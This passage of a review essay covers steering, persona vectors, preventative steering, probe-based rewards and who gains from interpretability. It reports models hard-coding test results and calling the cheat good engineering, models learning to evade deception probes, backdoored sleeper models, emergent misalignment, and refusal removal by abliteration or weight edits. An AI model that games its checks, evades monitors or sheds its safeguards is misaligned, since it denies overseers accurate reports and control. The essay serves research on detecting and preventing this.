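The difference of means lost about 0.8 points of relevance for every point of concept it gained, while the better prompt lost about 0.1. Yang and colleagues left out any method that raised the overall score by less than 0.1, which excluded the SAE methods and the linear probe from the comparison.

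Fine-tuning did not clearly beat prompting either. LoRA expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting but lost almost three times as much relevance. Fine-tuning all the weights, which Yang and colleagues had the resources to test on only a few concepts, lost even more relevance. So developers' usual practice of prompting first and training only if that fails looks sensible for this kind of task.

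The two prompts differ from each other by as much as some of the internal methods do. A language model wrote one of them, a short text tailored to each concept, and the other is a template with the concept filled in. RePS expresses concepts more strongly than the template prompt but less strongly than the tailored one, so a study's conclusion would depend on which prompt it used.

The ranking has limitations. SteerScope used two fairly small models and applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which may suit some methods better than others. It also gave eleven measures equal weight, whereas a company that cares more about jailbreaks than mathematics might weight them differently. On some individual abilities, particular steering methods did less harm than the prompt. A-PSR's best concept score was also higher than any prompt's, so someone who needs a very strong effect and can accept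 the damage has a reason to use it.

Checking only that steering still works in another language, such as Korean, can miss a larger loss of relevance. The difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but the relevance it lost rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the others. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to write steering vectors from descriptions, showed the same pattern, with its loss rising from 0.34 to 0.72. The loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

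### Where the side effects come from

Steering a model toward or away from one concept probably also shifts others, for better or worse, because the concepts are entangled. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the steered concept, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. If steering simply damaged the model, every score would get worse in both directions.

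Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had found the same problem in 2024, when they steered features related to social bias. Steering was usable only within a limited range of strengths, and even within that range a feature could change biases it was not aimed at. Overlap between directions is one possible cause, but even directions at right angles can affect the same behaviour through later layers. Yang and colleagues cite other studies reporting that steering can also change how often a model refuses and how easily a jailbreak succeeds, so a harmless-looking adjustment may weaken a safeguard.

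Side effects grew with the strength of the intervention for most of the adjustable methods. Entanglement explains this, but it doesn't explain why the same intervention works on one prompt and fails on the next. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varies widely between inputs, and that on some inputs it is the opposite of what was intended. An average can hide this variation. If a vector raises a model's honesty score by 4 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on another 30, the average score still rises by 2.2 points.

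An internal intervention that fails on some inputs may be tolerable when it only controls style. Such failures are usually not tolerable in a safeguard, because people who want to get around it will look for the prompts on which it fails. Prompting and fine-tuning also fail on some inputs, so a fair comparison should consider which method fails less often and whether anyone can predict where it will fail. Few benchmarks so far report results for each input, which makes this comparison hard.

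### Single neurons as ready-made tools

All the trained methods need examples and computing time. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether the model's own neurons could be used instead, without either. As Astra's repair of Qwen showed, each MLP neuron already adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. Someone who knows what a neuron writes can steer the model with that vector and use the neuron's activity as a detector.

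They chose neurons in open-weight models using the passages that activated them most, automatically written descriptions, and the words their output vectors promoted, read with the Jacobian lens. Sometimes a Claude agent made the choice, and sometimes a simple similarity search did. The promoted words matter because descriptions based only on what activates a neuron can miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, but its automated description doesn't mention John.

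The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The weaker detection makes sense because a trained classifier can combine weak evidence from anywhere in the activation, while a few neurons capture only what they happen to respond to. Steering instead needs a direction that later layers will act on, and a neuron's output vector is one the network already uses.

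This result supports the value of understanding a model's internals more than the success of RePS does, because the researchers chose the neurons by what they represent and needed no labelled training examples. Its value for control is less clear. Matching trained steering methods is impressive for a method that needs almost no resources, but most of those trained methods still do worse than a well-written prompt in AxBench and SteerScope.

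### Trying to switch off sixteen backdoors

Topics are easy to control with a prompt. Backdoors, like the trojans in Casper's benchmark, are harder because they stay hidden until a trigger appears. People who download an altered copy of an open-weight model cannot easily tell whether it has a backdoor, and they can hardly write a prompt against one if they don't know what it does.

Steering seemed like it might help, because linear probes can predict such hidden behaviour almost perfectly and can be made without knowing the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic made them by contrasting the model's activations when it answered yes and no to general questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Pushing the model along a direction that separates safe from unsafe states so well might keep the model safe.

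In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

This is a safety-relevant example of the gap between prediction and control. Without the random directions for comparison, the probe direction might have appeared to work, since any strong push can disturb a backdoor.

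A direction built from the trigger itself did better. This suggests that steering can work on these backdoors if you know which direction to use. But someone who knows the trigger can just avoid it or filter it out, and a user who fears a hidden backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

The experiment also showed that some steered models did well on multiple-choice tests, the usual way of measuring damage, although their written answers had deteriorated. In a multiple-choice test, the model usually has to get only one token right. When it writes a full answer, the intervention acts on every token, and each mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has left a chat model intact.

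### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently as a result. If it could also recognise that someone was changing its activations, it might discount or report the change, and steering would lose one of its supposed advantages over prompting.

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey began a line of experiments in which researchers add a direction for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In the review *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, Shiller repeated several of these experiments on a wide range of open-weight models and found the results "fairly messy". One difficulty is that a model may deny noticing anything because it learned in training to deny having mental states. Another is that a model that names the injected concept, such as "ocean", may have detected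 the change or may just have become more likely to say the word.

Shiller concludes that explanations like these account for much of what looks like introspection. The models most likely to introspect are the largest commercial ones, and outsiders can't inspect their activations, so Shiller leaves it to the companies to show that their models are different.

Detecting steering and resisting it are separate abilities, and a model that can produce a suppressed behaviour in more than one way could resist steering without detecting it. For now, this redundancy is a bigger obstacle in practice than detection.

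### Jobs for which a prompt is no substitute

Steering has a clear advantage over prompting when an instruction would change the result. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test cannot tell it that this is not a test, because saying so raises suspicion. Anthropic used steering in its safety checks for this reason. Steering changes the model's activations without adding text to the conversation that the model could comment on, doubt or refuse.

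The same property helps against hostile users. A developer who wants a model to avoid a subject can say so in the system prompt, but a user can try to persuade the model to ignore the instruction. In the suppression tests by Wu and colleagues, jailbreaks written as prompts often got past such instructions, while models steered with RePS resisted them. RePS also suppressed concepts better than the older training objective did in the two larger models. This is one of the strongest results in favour of internal interventions, but it shows an advantage only over prompting, not fine-tuning. LoRA was one of the forms of RePS, and changing the weights also leaves the user with no instruction to argue against. The result also assumes that the attacker can only send text, since anyone with access to the weights can remove the vector.

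Prompts also give only crude control over the strength of an effect. A developer can ask a model to be slightly or much more formal, but its output may not change in even steps. A steering strength can take any value, although Hewitt's counterexamples mean that developers still have to check what happens between settings.

Intervening on a model's internals can also help researchers study why it behaves as it does. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to know why a model's description of its own appetite for risk matches its choices so poorly. Earlier studies had used prompts, so the mismatch could have come from the wording. Steering let them apply the same change at the same strength while the model filled in a questionnaire and while it made risky choices. They tested nine ways of making a steering vector, so their finding that self-description and behavior follow largely separate directions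 does not depend on a single method.

Finally, some jobs involve finding a behaviour that nobody has yet described. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the same models before fine-tuning, and used the differences to help an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. Other auditors ask the model many questions but have to guess what to ask about, whereas knowing which neurons changed most gives an auditor at least some idea of where to begin.

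These uses are narrower than the general goal of controlling models through their internals. Most are in testing and research, and suppression is the main one that would affect a product people use.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The results so far depend heavily on details that are easy to overlook. Every method has to be tested with the same model, prompts and judge, but it is harder to make the preparation equal. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares two steering methods with two kinds of fine-tuning on 11 tasks. Its comparison is unusually careful: all four methods make equally small interventions at every token, and both steering methods use identical vectors. Yet the steering methods use two datasets, one to find the vector and one to set its strength. Fine-tuning can use only the second, because the first contains labeled prompts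 without the finished answers that fine-tuning needs. A comparison could reasonably give each method all the data it can use or give every method the same data, and these two rules may produce different winners.

The paper tests each task on 50 prompts. If a method succeeds on half of them, chance alone gives that figure a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A lead of 10 points on a single task could easily be luck, though a method that leads on most of the 11 tasks would have a better claim.

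A fair comparison also requires similar effort on each method. Researchers who try dozens of layers and strengths for their own method but write only one prompt for the baseline will tend to find that their method wins. They also need to choose the strength using different prompts from the ones they report results on. Yang and colleagues chose their strengths on the main test set and acknowledge that this may make the methods look better than they are, but they kept the same strengths when they tested other languages.

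Differences in strength cause the most trouble, because a method can always show a larger effect by accepting more damage, or less damage by accepting a smaller effect. On the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, while the better prompt raised concept by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. To tell which is more efficient, one would have to turn A-PSR down until it also gained 0.96, then compare the losses in relevance. SteerScope makes this kind of comparison by plotting a curve for each adjustable method over its whole range of strengths. Damage also has to be measured on written answers, for the reason Harabor and colleagues found. Applying a push of the same strength along random directions shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have produced.

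Even a comparison that meets all these conditions tests the methods against each other. A developer considering steering has normally already written a good prompt and fine-tuned the model, and wants to know what steering would add. To measure that, researchers would keep the best prompt and fine-tuning fixed and test the model with and without steering.

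## What happens when internals are used to guide training

Researchers can use their knowledge of a model's internals to influence what fine-tuning teaches it, so that the finished model behaves better without steering. They can use that knowledge to choose training examples, change the model's activations during training, or compute the score that training tries to raise. Critics object most strongly to using internals to compute the score, because a model trained to score well on a monitor may learn to evade it.

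### From a description to a vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for one character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, whereas the Assistant Axis measures distance from a whole character. Researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

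*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a persona vector for a trait. A language model answers questions chosen to bring out the trait, first with a prompt to show it and then with a prompt to show its opposite. A second model discards answers that don't fit their prompt. The researchers then run the model they are studying on both sets of answers, average its activations over all the answer tokens in each set, and take the difference between the two means as the persona vector, v.

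Developers can then monitor a model by measuring h·v as it runs. A rise suggests the trait is strengthening. They can also screen training data by running the model on each example and setting aside those whose activations extend unusually far along v. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, has done something similar with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ai2, an American non-profit that releases open models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used its training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test targeted fixes.

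If a model has already acquired the trait, developers can subtract v from its activations while it runs, but this can damage the model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used subtraction to reduce sycophancy and hallucination to below 6 per cent in three open-weight models. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent in every case except hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell to 40 per cent at the strongest setting. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) recommended intervening during training instead, because this preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

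### Adding a bad trait in order to prevent it

Preventative steering is meant to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait from its training data. During training, the researchers push the model towards the trait by adding the trait's vector, multiplied by a strength ε. They stop adding the vector once training ends.

A one-dimensional example shows why the model can end up less evil than it started. Suppose its activations have a value of 1 along a direction for evil, and a value of 5 would best predict the evil answers in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the value is close to 5. If researchers add a vector that raises the value by 4 during training, the value is already 5 and the weights don't need to change. If the vector raises it by 6, the value is 7, and training changes the weights to lower it by 2. Once the researchers remove the vector, the value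 is −1, lower than it was at the start.

Grant and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B with a dataset of cruel advice. Another model rated how evil the answers to 20 questions were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 92. Preventative steering lowered the score to 63 at a strength of 1, 33 at a strength of 2, and 3 at a strength of 9. A random vector of the same size as the one used at strength 2 gave almost no protection, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

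One common explanation, that the vector "explains away" the evil in the data and leaves less for the weights to learn, covers only the case where the push is exactly right. On that explanation, adding the vector should make the training answers easier to predict, but it did so only up to a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, the prediction error was higher than with no vector (3.97 compared with 3.70), yet the protection kept improving, which fits the overshoot in the example.

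The same pattern follows from calculus. Because the researchers add εv at every token, the slope of the loss L with respect to ε is

dL/dε = sum over tokens of (∇L · v)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at that token. While this slope is negative, more of the trait would reduce the loss, so training strengthens it. Past the lowest point the slope is positive and training weakens it. For evil in Qwen, the lowest point came at a strength of about 0.75.

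Grant and colleagues also tested whether this reversal causes the protection. Without adding any vector, they made the training signal always point away from evil. After one pass through the evil data, the model's evil score was 0.5 instead of 90. When they made the signal point towards evil while the model trained on harmless data, it scored 98. But removing the part of the signal that lay along the evil direction changed almost nothing, so the model can acquire the trait in other ways. The reversal is one cause of the protection, and the researchers don't claim to have found the others.

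Still, this partial account led to two correct predictions. Before any fine-tuning, gradient measurements suggested that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy, but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. Earlier steering research rarely predicted results this way. The measurement is not a guarantee, though. For hallucination in the same model, the gradient reversed as hoped, but the score fell only from 99 to 86.

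### What else the vector changes

Preventative steering also makes it harder for a model to learn things that developers want it to learn. In one test, Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a well-targeted defence would let the model pick up. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote 99 per cent of its text in capitals. With steering at a strength of 2, it wrote 51 per cent in capitals.

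A prompt can have much the same effect. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers first taught a model to write in capitals when the system prompt named it Alice. With that prompt in place, they then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Without the prompt, the model became more likely to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization. The prompt already made the model write in capitals, so the training mainly taught it to answer in Spanish.

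Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at strengths matched as closely as they could. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts held the evil score to 0.9, while preventative steering left it at 56. Steering did much better at removing a trait the model already had. When an evil version of Qwen continued training on evil data, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with undefended training, while a set of three prompts lowered it by less than one. Neither method is always better, and the lost capitals weaken the case for choosing steering for its precision.

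Tang and colleagues looked for side effects on refusal, which the earlier MMLU tests could not have detected. Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 72 to 4 per cent as steering grew stronger, while the model still showed the hallucination trait at 77 per cent. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal by itself, and steering may have mostly undone that damage.

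The change here was welcome but unintended, and steering against sycophancy gave less reassuring results. In Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose slightly, from 8 to 12 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent, although a third test showed an improvement. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

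### The characters behind emergent misalignment

Persona vectors require someone to name a trait in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI started instead from a behaviour they could not explain. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers reproduced this effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

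The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and used it to compare the model before and after the bad fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen on 44 test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

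The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

These features suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious character, one of many that the model can already imitate. Strengthening this character is an easy way to fit the examples because it makes insecure code or harmful advice more probable. But the character also has other habits, which appear in answers about money or politics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the relevant directions before any bad fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that they are just a by-product of misalignment.

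The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the misalignment tests detected nothing until bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

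After 35 steps of ordinary training on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. As in Amodei's plan, researchers read the model's internals to diagnose the problem and used only ordinary training to fix it.

Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did. This fits Nanda's rule that SAEs are most useful when nobody yet knows which concept matters. Wang's team also acknowledges that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it with a few dozen questions, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training.

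### Removing a concept while the model learns

Once researchers have found an unwanted concept, they can also remove it during training. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning, which applies directional ablation at every training step. In the earlier example, this sets the value along the evil direction to 0, whatever the weights produce. Raising the value would no longer help the model predict evil answers, so the training signal along that direction disappears at the ablated layer. Researchers hope the model will then learn the task without the concept. After training, they stop the ablation and the model runs normally.

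The method depends on finding all the important directions, because training may still strengthen the concept through any that were missed. Preventative steering has the same weakness, but it can push the model's own value below its starting point.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested concept ablation on a different problem, the traces that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves in a model's activations. These traces appear even on unrelated text and reveal what the training was about. Ablation at the middle layer reduced them modestly, but substantial traces remained in every model. This is evidence against assuming that ablation fully removes whatever concept researchers choose, though it doesn't show that the method fails against emergent misalignment.

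### A probe's score as the reward

Goodfire went further by using internals to decide which answers training should reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B. Training against such claims normally requires a powerful model to check each one with a web search, which is expensive. The researchers instead used probes on Gemma's activations to estimate how likely a claim was to be true.

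One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When it flags a claim, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the response, and the reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

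Goodfire's main result is a 58 per cent reduction in false claims, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from the model being more accurate in the rest of an answer after these were inserted. The full system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each response. Running the untrained model with the same probes and inserting its corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31 per cent, so about half of the 58 per cent reduction did not require training on internals.

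The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. Its MMLU score fell by two points, and its other benchmark scores hardly changed. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking with Gemini and web search would have cost $344,000. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so its mistakes could have made the method look better than it was, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

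Some researchers see using probes as rewards as a step towards designing models intentionally. Developers often train a separate reward model to imitate human judgements, but a large network can fit the same judgements in many ways, and training tends to exploit the reward model's errors. A probe is much simpler and draws on a concept the model already has. In principle, developers could therefore choose which concept to reward, rather than hope that a reward model has learned the right one.

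### The most forbidden technique

This proposal faces an older objection. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts, but also bad ones that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is to train only on a model's output, never on the tools that show how the model arrived at it, because developers need those tools to detect misbehavior.

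Suppose a model has 100 ways to cheat and a probe detects 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, the model cheats less. But the probe now detects none of the cheating that remains, and a developer who relies on it will conclude that the model is honest. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection. Further training keeps producing new bad behaviours, training removes those the detector catches, and after many rounds the ones left are those it misses. The post proposes that companies run safety evaluations on the model from before such training, and publish that version too.

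Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* made the dispute public in February 2026, when Benson (2026) asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was doing exactly what people had warned against. Goodfire said it knew about the risks, and it later offered the method to customers in a trial version of Silico, its model-training platform.

### When models learn to evade a probe

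The review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* collects experiments on when evasion happens. Much of its case comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, who distinguish direct from indirect pressure. If developers put a probe's score straight into the loss, the gradient runs back through the probe and shows training exactly how to change the activations to lower the score. The usual kind of reinforcement learning doesn't do this. In simplified form, it updates the weights by

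w → w + η·A·∇log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the answer y, and A measures how much better y scored than the model's other answers. The probe affects only A. It can make an answer more or less likely, but nothing in the update teaches the model to write the same answer with different activations.

Indirect pressure can still cause evasion, because the model can change what it writes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks in which they could cheat by hard-coding the expected results. Some learned to describe hard-coding as good engineering, or to cheat and then admit it. Others filled the context with distracting text. The probe still scored these answers well when the original model processed them, so the text itself was causing the evasion.

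A stronger penalty for triggering the probe made honest solutions more likely. So did a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities, because the original model was unlikely to produce the convoluted excuses. With both penalties high enough, all four models became honest and solved as many tasks as models that had never had a reason to cheat.

The experiments also showed that general deception probes can stop working even when no probe is used in training. When reinforcement learning rewarded hard-coding, their AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had also become more likely to call hard-coding acceptable, which suggests that they no longer represented it as deceptive. A new probe trained on the task detected hard-coding perfectly. Following Mowshowitz's rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working, and developers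 have to retest their probes after any substantial training.

Other experiments were less favourable to training on internals. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that got past a probe. About 30 per cent of the evasion remained when they fed identical text through the original and trained models, so training had changed the activations themselves. No honest answer could earn a high reward in this setup, whereas Taufeeque's models could succeed by solving the task. *Steering RL Training*, another project in the review, used a probe that was only about 80 per cent accurate to penalise cheating on programming problems. Cheating disappeared in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

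Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model has a good honest answer available. This also helps explain Goodfire's result, since a model can fairly easily learn to state what it knows and admit uncertainty about the rest. Prasad and colleagues added another protection. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the answers of the model being trained, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. After training, the probes worked about equally well on either model's activations, though the researchers acknowledge that further training might change this.

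Extending these results to deception by a much more capable model would be risky. Training may reward such a model's deceptive answers more than its honest ones, and developers may not be able to tell which answers are honest. The existing experiments worked because researchers could check for cheating without the probe.

### How far the objection reaches

Mowshowitz's objection applies most directly when a probe's score is part of the reward, and even more strongly when the gradient runs through the probe. The review's answer is to keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking. Researchers can train new probes on other data or at other layers. New checks are harder to create for a model's written reasoning, because if training on that reasoning moves a plan out of the text, no monitor of the text will find it. But held-out probes help only if they fail independently of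 the one in the reward, and researchers are still studying how often they do.

Filtering training data creates much less pressure, because training doesn't reward the model for producing activations that look clean. Some selection still takes place, since any bad trait the model learns from the remaining examples comes from data that the filter missed. The same filter is therefore a poor way to certify the finished model. The pressure grows if developers keep changing the data and retraining until the reading looks good. Amodei's plan to scan, retrain and scan again carries this risk too, even though its training methods are ordinary.

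Preventative steering and concept ablation change the gradient without rewarding the model for a good reading. The model still learns only to predict its training text, so the argument from natural selection doesn't apply. But these methods can still make the reading unreliable. After preventative steering, Qwen's activations extended 7 units less far along the evil direction than the original model's. By that measure, it would look less evil than before it saw the evil data, yet at this steering strength it still scored about 33 for evil. Developers who use a vector in training therefore need a different way to check for the trait afterwards, even if the model hasn't learned to evade detection.

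### Goodfire and OpenAI

The dispute now concerns the training of leading commercial models. In 2026, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

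On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from within the company. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

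The announcement doesn't commit OpenAI to rewarding models for their probe scores. OpenAI could use faults found by Goodfire to correct the training data, as Anthropic did with the Russian replies. But if Goodfire's findings repeatedly shape training, its tools will become a less independent test of the resulting model. Two of the other organisations could provide a separate check. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

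## Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Goodfire builds its tools for people who want to improve a model, but someone who wants a model without safeguards could use much of the same knowledge, as the refusal study showed. Interpretability research is therefore dual-use, as is much of what models know. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a model that understands chemistry, which could help scientists or someone developing weapons.

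*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) attributes most of the effect of safety training to about 5 per cent of a model's neurons. Copying those neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into one without that training restored more than 90 per cent of the safety performance. The same neurons helped to detect unsafe answers before the model wrote them. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* traces safety to less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters. Defenders can use these findings to choose which parts of the network to monitor and protect, but attackers can also use them to choose which parts to disable.

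Attackers also have the easier task. An altered model that complies with 95 per cent of harmful requests serves its user well, whereas a safeguard that stops 95 per cent of attempts may not last an afternoon. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

### Who holds the weights

How much attackers or defenders can do with knowledge of where a model's safeguards are depends mostly on their access to the model. Changing a model's internals requires its weights. Once a company releases the weights, it can't take them back or stop people from altering the model. Users of a closed model can only send and receive text, so only the developer can change its internals.

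Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When the prompt suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent because the model was withholding what it knew. An intervention on the model's internals brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. An outsider could not repeat this on Haiku, whose weights are not public, but could try something similar on any open-weight model.

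Anthropic relied on this asymmetry in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it says have the same underlying weights. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners can use it. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run them without the classifiers.

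Some services fall in between, such as Goodfire's Ember, which let customers steer a model's features through Goodfire's own servers. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath presents this as a way to find a model's vulnerabilities and describes the company's precautions against misuse. These precautions apply only to people who use the service, and anyone who wanted to avoid them could download an open-weight model instead.

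As of December 2026, people can remove an open-weight model's refusals while keeping most of its abilities. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer releases are not always harder to alter in this way than their predecessors. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models whose names advertise the change. Some have been downloaded millions of times. Download counts don't measure misuse, since one person may download a model many times and some people use these models for safety research.

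### What interpretability adds for an attacker

People could already remove a model's safeguards by ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can even weaken them by accident, as seems to have happened when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on hallucinated answers. Interpretability can make removing safeguards cheaper and less damaging to the model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their work made removal easier, but they did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove safeguards.

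Their argument is persuasive about skilled attackers, who would have succeeded anyway. Unskilled attackers gain more from a cheaper method, but only until someone uploads an altered model that the rest can download. The 9,000 models therefore show that safeguards in open weights are weak, but not how much interpretability contributed, because many of them would probably exist in a fine-tuned version even if no one had studied refusal directions.

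Interpretability has so far given attackers little visible help against closed models. Attackers can reach those models only through text, and researchers developed the widely applicable attacks that Segerie cited without interpreting any internals. By studying an open model, attackers might still find prompts that also work on a closed one.

Control through internal structure may add more to attacks on people who download models. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report that very small edits to a model's weights can plant a hidden behaviour, and that automated detectors flagged 91.4 per cent of the edited models but also 9.7 per cent of clean ones. Suppose 90 of 9,000 shared models had such an edit. The detectors would catch about 82 of them but also flag about 864 clean models, so fewer than one in ten flagged models would be dangerous. The detectors would be useful for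 choosing which models to inspect more closely, but too inaccurate for removing models automatically.

### Probes that screen traffic

Detecting misuse is the clearest practical use that developers of closed models have found for model internals. A company can have a second language model read every request, but this is expensive. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra computation.

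Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their first difficulty was length. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average, which fails when a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, so the prompt looks harmless. The researchers' solution was to compute a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keep the highest:

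score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. In the example, a window inside the harmful request would score 5 no matter how much code surrounded it.

The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets. Wrongly flagging an ordinary request counts ten times as much as missing an attack.

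| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Probe with windows | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Probe with a simple average | 1.1% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |

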